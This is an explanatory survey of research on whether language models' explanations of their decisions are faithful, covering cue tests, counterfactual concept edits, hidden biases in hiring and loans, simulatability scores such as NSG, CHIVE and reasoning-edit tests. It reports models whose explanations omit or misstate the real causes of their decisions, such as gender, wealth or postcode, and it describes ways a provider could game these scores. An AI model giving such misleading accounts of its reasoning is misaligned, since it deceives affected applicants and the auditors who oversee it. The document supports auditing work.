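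The number and quality of worked examples in the prompt also significantly affected measured faithfulness in the three models that McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*. Siegel and colleagues found that length had a similar effect. Models that imitated short human explanations mentioned fewer words, whether or not those words were influential. A mention score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and an auditor who tests a bank's model with a different prompt may be scoring explanations that no applicant will receive.

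### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every explanation that omits the cue as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of a model's computation, so such an explanation may be incomplete but accurate in everything it includes.

They tested this idea by sampling 128 responses to each question and calculating the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue. If the model had left the cue out only for brevity, they expected more attempts to make a mention more likely. With a professor's opinion as the cue, the chance for Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, rose to almost 0.9 at 16 attempts. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For cues hidden in tags or in black squares beside the answers, extra attempts had little effect on any model.

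The 0.9 is weak reassurance, because a model that mentioned the cue in only 13% of its explanations would reach about 0.9 in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). An applicant gets one letter, and 87% of such letters would omit the factor that decided the case. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing cue doesn't make the rest of the explanation false. But the omission is the problem for the applicant, and the explanation would also fail Barez and colleagues' completeness condition.

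### From planted cues to real decisions

A cue test covers only the cue that the tester planted. Models may also learn to ignore hints this crude, which would leave little to score. In Young's experiments, cues changed the answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs on average, depending on the model, and the figures don't establish a trend over time. One much weaker cue, moving the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers in 5,976 runs, and Young left it out of the comparison between cues. A model that resisted every planted cue would have no mention rate, but something subtler, such as the tone of an application, could still influence it.

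*Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs counterfactual experiments on models' ordinary behaviour, without planting a cue chosen in advance. It found chains of thought that omitted important parts of the decision. Some didn't state a false cause, but a reader still couldn't have used them to predict what the model would do.

Matton tests whole concepts, such as a candidate's age or gender, instead of single words. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. Three quantities then give the score:

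- The causal effect of a concept is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the change. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that treat the concept as a reason.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in the question.

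In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man for a nursing job 74% of the time. When Matton swapped their genders and kept everything else the same, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

Another question was which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was "generally incompetent". OpenAI's GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited ambiguous evidence. When Matton removed the men's wealth from the question, the model frequently chose the one who had asked for help. Wealth had a causal effect of 0.64, but no explanation mentioned it, while all of them mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. The faithfulness score was −0.34. Matton attributes the refusal to safety training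 that steers models away from judging people by social identity, which may be a good reason to refuse but is not the reason the explanations gave.

On 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking could easily be wrong. Scores were lower on medical exam questions, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. In one question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's answer depended most on her mental state on arrival, which its explanations never mentioned. They always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

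MIT CSAIL's summary *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* points out that users can't easily tell what it means for an explanation to be 0.63 faithful. On the bake-sale question, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though wealth had a causal effect of 0.28 and only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth. Matton therefore also reports which kinds of concept the explanations leave out, which is more useful to an auditor than the score.

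A correlation over concepts also gives an explanation credit for leaving out irrelevant details. Suppose income and postcode affect a loan decision equally, and the explanation always cites income and never the postcode. If the form contains one irrelevant detail that the explanation rightly leaves out, the plain correlation is 0.50. With ten irrelevant details, it is 0.67. The longer form makes the explanation look more faithful, even though it still omits the postcode. Matton's method pools results across questions, which makes the estimates steadier but doesn't remove this effect.

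### Unmentioned biases in hiring, loans and admissions

The religion example comes from an experiment in which Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three kinds of decision. A language model read 30 applications for each kind of decision and proposed factors that might sway the outcome. For each factor, it wrote paired versions of the applications, one promoting the factor and one diminishing or removing it. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a factor as an unmentioned bias if it flipped decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other and the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

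They found unmentioned gender effects in five of the seven models for hiring and five for loans. Every flagged gender effect favoured women, and every flagged effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The hiring effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Other factors were harder to anticipate. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a loan approval rate 4.8 percentage points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and 4.4 points higher when the application was formal in tone. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention any language.

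As a check, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B instructions to favour or disfavour certain factors, either secretly or openly. The method caught 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. That supports its findings on the factors it tested, but the method can't find a bias unless the language model proposes the relevant factor. If the language model doesn't propose postcodes, a bank that refuses loans by postcode will pass. The edits can also change more than intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. Some unmentioned factors could also be legitimate criteria that the deciding model left out of its explanation.

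Another limit is that the study counts a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In loan decisions, however, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method found no unmentioned biases in Grok's university admissions decisions, because it had filtered out 87% of the proposed factors as ones Grok already discussed. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent model overall, but add that the underlying biases still exist.

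An explanation can mention a factor without admitting how much it affected the decision. If the bank's letter said that the model had noted the applicant's postcode but given it no importance, the postcode would count as mentioned even if it had determined the decision. A provider could therefore eliminate most of its unmentioned biases by having the model list every demographic detail and call each one irrelevant.

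## Scores that check whether the explanation helps predict the system

An explanation of one decision should help its reader predict the next. If the bank's model refuses an applicant and the letter cites low income, a reader would expect the model to approve a similar applicant who earns more, and to refuse one who earns the same but lives in another postcode. An auditor can test both predictions by submitting those applications. If the model does use the postcode, a letter that mentions it only to call it irrelevant gets no credit under this approach, because the reader would wrongly predict that a new postcode would change nothing.

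Simulatability is how well a person or another language model can predict a model's decisions after reading its explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested self-explanations by asking for predictions on counterfactual inputs. It scored precision, which is how often the predictions match what the model does, and generality, which is how far the explanation reaches beyond the original input. An input counts as "unsimulatable" if the explanation gives no basis for a prediction on it.

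### Gain over guessing

A predictor can often be right without any explanation. A model that refused one applicant will probably refuse another who is nearly identical. Testers therefore ask for two forecasts, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input. It then sees the same material plus the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

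Simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it)

A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors forecast the bank's decisions with an accuracy of 0.70 from the applications alone and 0.79 with the explanations. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanations made the forecasts worse. Dividing by the possible gain magnifies small differences when the baseline is high. A rise from 0.95 to 0.96 gives an NSG of 0.20, while a rise from 0.70 to 0.71 gives 0.03.

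The score was a response to a practical problem with planted cues, which is that some models ignore them. In a plain-language summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the cues reliably and that Anthropic dropped the cue test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Young's cues still changed at least a fifth of answers on average, so cues still work in some tests. A forecasting test avoids the problem because it doesn't need to trick the model. Any model should change its decision when something relevant changes.

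### Eighteen models, 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues turned each record in seven public datasets into a short description. Six of the datasets are used for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The seventh consists of driving dilemmas. For the six prediction tasks, each counterfactual is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. This avoids describing people who are very unlikely to exist. When the researchers tried Matton's method of changing one concept at a time, it produced descriptions of an executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

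They tested 18 models from five families on 1,000 pairs from each dataset. Five language models served as predictors, and four of those were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped on average:

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
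| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

A small open model from Google scored highest, ahead of every commercial system. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves better. Scores depended more on the subject than on the model. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning a predictor would have done better without its explanations.

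Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the resulting limit by imagining a predictor that always knows a model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, against the 35.6% they measured, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

They also found that the Qwen models' explanations for users had a higher NSG than their private reasoning. Young, however, had found that planted cues appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the final answer. The two results are compatible because a long text can contain more of the truth and still leave a predictor unsure which parts mattered. The reasoning texts averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, and the prompt had asked for the important factors for the explanation but not for the reasoning.

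### Does a model know its own reasons better?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
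| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet stressed a low salary and a junior post for someone of her age and education. The counterfactual employee had a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer after reading that model's explanation, but not after reading the other model's.

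Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but between 88% and 95% of the benefit (middle column) was also available from a text about a different model's decision. Perhaps models from different companies weigh age and salary in much the same way, so an account of one is roughly true of another, or perhaps the predictors only needed a reminder of the usual reasons. Either way, most of an NSG of 0.30 is not evidence that a model has reported on its own workings. Even the remainder may not come from introspection, since Mayne and colleagues note that a model could have learned facts about itself in training.

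### Explanations that misled every predictor

An average score can hide harmful explanations. Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong forecast after reading it. The share was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and between about 6% and 9% for the commercial models they listed. The definition does not require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation, so the count may include cases that were hard to forecast anyway.

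One of these cases is the driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 dropped its stated principle after the researchers swapped the sexes. The car could hit a barrier and kill its passengers, or swerve into pedestrians who were crossing on a red signal. When GPT-5.2 first chose the barrier, it also argued that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they cross illegally. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar argument and made the same switch. Neither explanation mentioned sex, so a reader who believed either one would have predicted the barrier both times.

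In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive post earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education did not. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the two women differed in both, the test can't show which of them mattered. This is a limitation of using real records as counterfactuals.

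In the income data, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy was the feature that raised that risk most, by a factor of 1.83. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly struggle to put complicated judgements into words and are not hiding social bias. That may be true of these datasets, but this kind of analysis could easily miss effects as small as the hidden ones Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring and loan decisions, which were only a few percentage points.

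This kind of score can't assess some explanations. In one dilemma where both options led to the same number of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily" because the instructions required an answer. A reader who believes this should give each option a 50% chance. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question, so they couldn't check whether the model's choices were evenly split.

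### CHIVE and unexpected behaviour

A model can explain its decisions more easily when each input is a tidy record with a dozen features. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues looked for harder cases in ordinary conversations. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds surprising behaviour in a model and runs experiments to find its cause.

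CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new responses for each. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and these names misled the model. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses.

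Each experiment then becomes a test question in which a predictor reads about an edit and judges whether it would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is yes if the measured change was 50 points or more and no if it was 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues left out edits with effects in between, where chance could decide the label. The "no" questions are not easy to spot, because they come from ideas that the investigator had thought worth testing. Further checks removed questions where the cause was vague, the effect did not recur or the edit changed several things at once.

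A chain of thought is often of little use for answering such questions. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was last on the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

### Why reading the model's internals did not help

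If a model's own account is unreliable, a tool that reads its internal activity might do better. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in ordinary sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and could consult a tool up to five times per question.

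None of the tools improved its forecasts. The researchers measured the chance that the predictor rated a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Gemma 3 27B, this was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 also gained nothing as the predictor, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

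The tools usually picked up both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but not the link between them. Among 479 questions where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the cause in three. It gave weaker clues in 47% of them, but also in 30% of the questions where the edit made no difference, and the predictor could already see most of what the clues contained. When the predictor found no stated cause, it tended to conclude that the edit would not matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

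In one failure, a user asked for information about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, the only place it appeared in the prompt. xQc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. It had answered correctly without the descriptions.

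The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a strange habit. What the tools detected in those tests stood out because it appeared nowhere in the prompt, whereas in CHIVE's cases the cause is in the prompt, among many other details. The result doesn't rule out all internal methods, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read the model's internal activity. Methods that alter the activity and observe the effect can test causes directly, but they come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast.

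### Training models to forecast themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer the yes-or-no questions about their own responses. Both improved substantially on new questions and came close to Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The skill carried over to planted cues, which the training had not included. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged personal disputes after the user had given an opinion. The researchers then showed it each verdict and asked whether the verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't.

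This skill didn't depend on a model having special access to itself. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own. This seems to conflict with the privileged knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, although the tasks differ and a larger training set might have revealed that a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

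Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The training text named the causes of the behaviour and the experiments that supported them. The researchers gave the models' explanations to five predictors of different strengths. The explanations had helped none of the predictors before training, but afterwards they helped the weak ones and made the strong ones predict worse.

This seems to have happened because the models learned the style of a good investigation better than its content. They wrote confident, specific statements about which edits would change their behaviour, and many were wrong. A weak predictor gets little from a long, messy conversation, so even unreliable statements can improve its predictions. A strong predictor already interprets the conversation well and loses accuracy when it relies on a false statement. The same problem appeared in the personal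 disputes. When asked to explain its verdict, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed it to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% where it hadn't. It had learned to admit the influence without learning to recognise when it was present. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the positive NSG scores because the tasks were different. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary classifications, where the usual reasons are often the right ones. CHIVE selects behaviour that would surprise a reader, so a plausible explanation does little to help the reader predict it. This is discouraging for auditors, because surprising decisions most need explaining.

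### Do people gain as much as models?

Nearly all these predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, for an NSG of about 0.05. Over the same questions, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

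In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations than people did. A weaker judge model improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. The comparison is rough, because the judge models could decline to forecast while the people had to guess. But the judge's forecasts matched the people's only about 60% of the time, so a score that uses a model as the predictor is a poor guide to what an applicant would learn from her letter.

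The participants' notes give some idea of why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess. Some abandoned a correct forecast because of a vivid but irrelevant detail. One participant read that the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would also judge police officers' work dangerous.

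### The choice of cases and predictor

An explanation's NSG depends on which counterfactuals the tester chooses. Mayne and colleagues found that it fell steadily as the counterfactuals moved further from the original. Distant counterfactuals also test knowledge that an explanation can't be expected to contain. In an example they take from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The counterfactual asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the predictor has to know what the model believes about dollar bills.

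Hong and Roth compared seven ways of changing a question and found that the most revealing one depended on which judge was making the predictions. Swapping a key term for a related one gave the weaker judge some of its largest gains. The stronger judge gained more reliably from changes to a quantifier, such as "all" to "some". A provider could try several sets of cases and publish the best result. It could also vary only income and debt. A letter that cites income would then score well, and the influence of the postcode would not be tested.

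The score also depends on the predictor's strength. In Mayne and colleagues' tests on the same set of models, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 0.34) and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 0.23). The five predictors agreed fairly well on which models explained themselves best, so rankings are safer to rely on than absolute scores.

An explanation can raise its score by exploiting predictors' tendency to forecast changes that don't happen. Without an explanation, predictors wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer. Explanations roughly halved these errors. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit, and it may be. But if most test cases leave the decision unchanged, a model could get part of the same improvement by ending every explanation with "small differences would not have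 altered this decision", which doesn't identify any factor behind the decision.

A predictor may also ignore the explanation and answer from its own knowledge, the problem named in the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026). *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses NSG, instructs its predictor to forecast the other model's behaviour and "not to answer the question yourself", but this may not be enough. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending without giving it any access to them. Its explanations scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and beat those of every system that had examined the classifiers. The language model's general knowledge of what usually predicts diabetes matched what the classifier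 had learned. When the researchers removed the most important feature from the reoffending data and retrained the classifier, the score on that task fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

Kim and colleagues don't measure how well the predictor does without an explanation, so their score is more exposed to this problem than NSG, which subtracts what the predictor already knew. Even so, Mayne and colleagues got their highest NSG on the same diabetes dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro identified the dataset by name in four of its answers.

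### Leaked answers

In the simplest form of the test, the predictor forecasts the decision being explained. An explanation can then score well just by revealing that decision. "The applicant does not meet our standard" lets anyone forecast a refusal but gives no reason for it.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for this by checking whether the predictor can name the decision from the explanation alone, without the input. It sorts the explanations into those that leak the decision and those that don't, computes the gain in each group and takes the plain average:

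LAS = (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others) / 2

Suppose 900 of the bank's 1,000 explanations leak the decision and raise accuracy by 0.30, while the other 100 raise it by 0.02. The overall gain is 0.272, but the LAS is (0.30 + 0.02)/2 = 0.16, because it weights the two groups equally to stop the leaking group from dominating the score. The paper doesn't treat leaking as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the decision obvious.

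Counterfactual tests remove most of this problem, because the predictor is given the original decision and has to forecast the decision in a changed case. But the explanation could still leak answers if the model can predict which cases the tester will use. The model could include its decisions on those cases, for example that the applicant would be approved with a higher income or refused with more debt. The forecasts would then be very accurate even if the explanation gave no reason for any of the decisions.

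### Explanations that claim little

Some versions of the test draw their cases from the explanation, so an explanation can score higher by supporting fewer forecasts. Suppose a bank tells an applicant in one letter that it refused her because she had no income. This letter supports forecasts for only 10 of 100 test applications, and all 10 are right. Another letter describes how the model weighs income, debt and job history. It supports 80 forecasts, of which 64 are right. The first letter's precision, the share of its forecasts that are right, is 1.0 and the second's is 0.8, although the second lets a reader forecast far more decisions.

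NSG avoids this by using the same cases for every explanation. If the predictor guesses the remaining applications with 70% accuracy, it gets 73 right with the first letter and 78 with the second. With a baseline of 70, the NSG is 0.10 for the first letter and 0.27 for the second.

Kim and colleagues tested a system that checks explanations before a user sees them. It splits a draft explanation into claims, edits the situation to test each one and drops those that fail. They tried it on programs trained to play a survival game. A language model derived five forecasts from each explanation, and the researchers ran the program to check them. The checked explanations scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. The researchers warn that an explanation making a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. A separate rating of how informative the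 explanations were stayed at 0.90, so the system probably didn't score higher just by cutting content, but a language model produced that rating too.

Even when the cases are fixed, a provider that mainly wants to avoid a bad score has a reason to keep its explanations vague. A letter stating that the bank "considered all relevant factors" would score about 0, while a specific but mistaken letter could score below 0, as the trained explanations did with CHIVE's strong predictors.

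### Right forecasts from wrong reasons

An explanation can also produce good forecasts because it names something that goes along with the real cause. Suppose the bank's model decides only by postcode, but people in the favoured postcodes usually earn more. An applicant receives a refusal that blames her income, and an auditor tests the explanation on 100 similar applications:

| Change from the original | Applications | Forecast from the letter | Actual decision |
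|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income and favoured postcode | 40 | Approve | Approve |
| Neither | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Higher income only | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Favoured postcode only | 5 | Refuse | Approve |

The forecasts are right for 90 of the 100 applications. If the predictor would have got 70 right without the letter, the NSG is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, almost twice the highest score among the 18 models, even though the stated reason is false. Realistic counterfactuals make a high score for a false reason more likely, because income and postcode tend to change together in real records. Matton's one-concept edits would expose the false reason at once, but they would also create some unlikely applicants. An auditor can use both kinds of counterfactual and report the ten applications in the last two rows separately.

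Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations in their study were faithful, and they point out that an explanation can improve forecasts even if the model made it up after the decision. Mayne and colleagues equate an NSG of 1 with perfect faithfulness, which is too strong for the same reason. They acknowledge that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that nobody knows whether the results would hold for a model with such an incentive.

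## Scores that check whether the stated reasoning produces the answer

Forecasting tests treat an explanation as a message to a reader. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text also becomes input for the words that follow, including the answer. A tester can therefore check the reasoning's causal faithfulness by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error

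Lanham and colleagues ran two such tests in 2023. In one, they cut off the chain of thought partway and made the model answer at once. In the other, they inserted an error into one of the steps. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the removed or altered text.

Suppose the bank's model writes that an applicant earns £2,000 a month and pays £900 towards debts, that this is 45% of her income, and that the bank's limit is 40%. It then refuses her. If the model still refuses when the tester cuts everything after the first figure, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. In the second test, the tester changes £900 to £300, which lowers the ratio to 15%, so the model should approve.

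An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have compared £300 with the application and gone back to the correct figure. Both cases get the same score, although the model took the text into account in the second. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because cutting the reasoning short may disrupt the model in the same way as deleting words from a review. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) add in *Breaking the Chain* that free-form reasoning often contains redundant or stylistic material, so it is hard to tell which parts should affect the answer.

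### Editing a result with a known consequence

Somov and colleagues reduced this guesswork by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate result. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items ticked. Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B ticked seven of the eight items and gave a grade of 7. The researchers removed one tick, left the student's answer unchanged and asked for the grade again. The model gave 6, as the rule requires.

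In another task, a model traces a short program line by line. One program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 becomes 4 and then 8. If the tester changes the 4 in the trace to a 7, the answer should become 14.

Somov and colleagues compute one score before the edit and another that covers both stages:

F_ID = (cases where the answer follows from the model's own intermediate result) / (all cases)

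F_Strong = (cases where the answer follows both before and after the edit) / (all cases)

F_ID measures only self-consistency, since a model could take its answer straight from the question and write a checklist to match. If 80 of 100 grades match the model's own checklist and 60 of those also follow an edit to the checklist, F_ID is 0.80 and F_Strong is 0.60. The 0.20 gap is the share of grades that seemed faithful but didn't follow the edit.

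One of the paper's examples shows why the score needs both conditions. Qwen-3 8B ticked four checklist items but gave a grade of 6. After the researchers corrected the checklist, leaving two ticks, it gave a grade of 2. The second grade follows the rule but the first doesn't, so the case should not count towards F_Strong, although the researchers present it as a successful correction.

Across 12 open models, the average gap was around 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks. These are the results for the smallest and largest Qwen models:

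| Task | 1.7B, F_ID | 1.7B, F_Strong | 235B, F_ID | 235B, F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Checking factual claims | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Checking statements against tables | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Tracing code | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

On code, the large model's answers usually matched its own trace but rarely matched an edited one. Somov and colleagues infer that capable models work out the answer from the program and bypass the trace. In chemistry grading, where the grade is harder to reach without the checklist, the large model's match rate fell much less when the trace was edited.

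Bypassing an edited trace can be reasonable. A model that answers 8 for an input of 3 gives the program's correct output, and the standard prompt didn't warn it that someone might alter the trace. When the researchers told Qwen-3 8B to treat the intermediate result as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", its F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on factual claims. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains at most part of the gap.

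More worryingly, models generally followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that corrected one. If a loan officer corrects a wrong entry in the bank's checklist, the loan might still be refused.

When ordinary software computed the answer and the model only had to pass it the intermediate result, the gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from difficulty with the calculation. That may be so, but the change also meant that the model was copying a result instead of deciding the answer. A bank could still use this arrangement to guarantee that its decisions depend on the checklist, but it would not control how the model fills the checklist in. The model could still tick "income too low" because of an unfavourable postcode.

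Few real decisions have a rule that links each intermediate result to a single correct answer. The tester also has to write into the model's response, which most commercial systems don't allow. Because the researchers switched off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode, their results don't cover models that reason privately at length.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a score that leaves the reasoning unedited. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, here applied to the words of the input. The tester hides many combinations of words and measures how much each word contributes, on average, to the probability of the answer. The tester then measures each input word's contribution to the explanation in the same way and compares the two patterns. The score runs from −1 to +1. *Can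 Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) describes a divergence between the patterns as the sign of an unfaithful explanation.

For the bank, the contributions might look like this:

| Input | Contribution to the refusal | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Debt | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Postcode | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Here it is 0.23/0.54 ≈ 0.43, a fairly low score, because the model used the postcode to make its decision but the income to explain it. Each extra word doubles the number of combinations, and 20 words give more than a million, so an exact calculation is rarely possible and testers usually have to estimate the values from a sample.

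CC-SHAP measures which inputs affected the wording of the explanation, but not what the explanation claims. A model might rely heavily on the postcode both to make its decision and to judge how strict to sound about income. The inputs' influence on the decision and on the explanation would then match closely, and the score would be high even if the explanation never mentioned the postcode.

### Tracing information from the prompt to the answer

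Information about the postcode can reach the answer through the reasoning or directly from the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure how much takes each route. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, and set three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning alone should leave little uncertainty about the answer, which they write as a low H(A | C).
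- **Completeness:** for someone who already has the reasoning, the prompt should add almost no information about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning should change the answer.

For sufficiency, a second model reads the reasoning and the researchers measure how unsure it is of the answer. For the other two, they block the model's attention to the prompt or to the reasoning while it answers, and compare the probabilities with those from a normal run. The necessity measure, KL-Nec, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in Matton's score:

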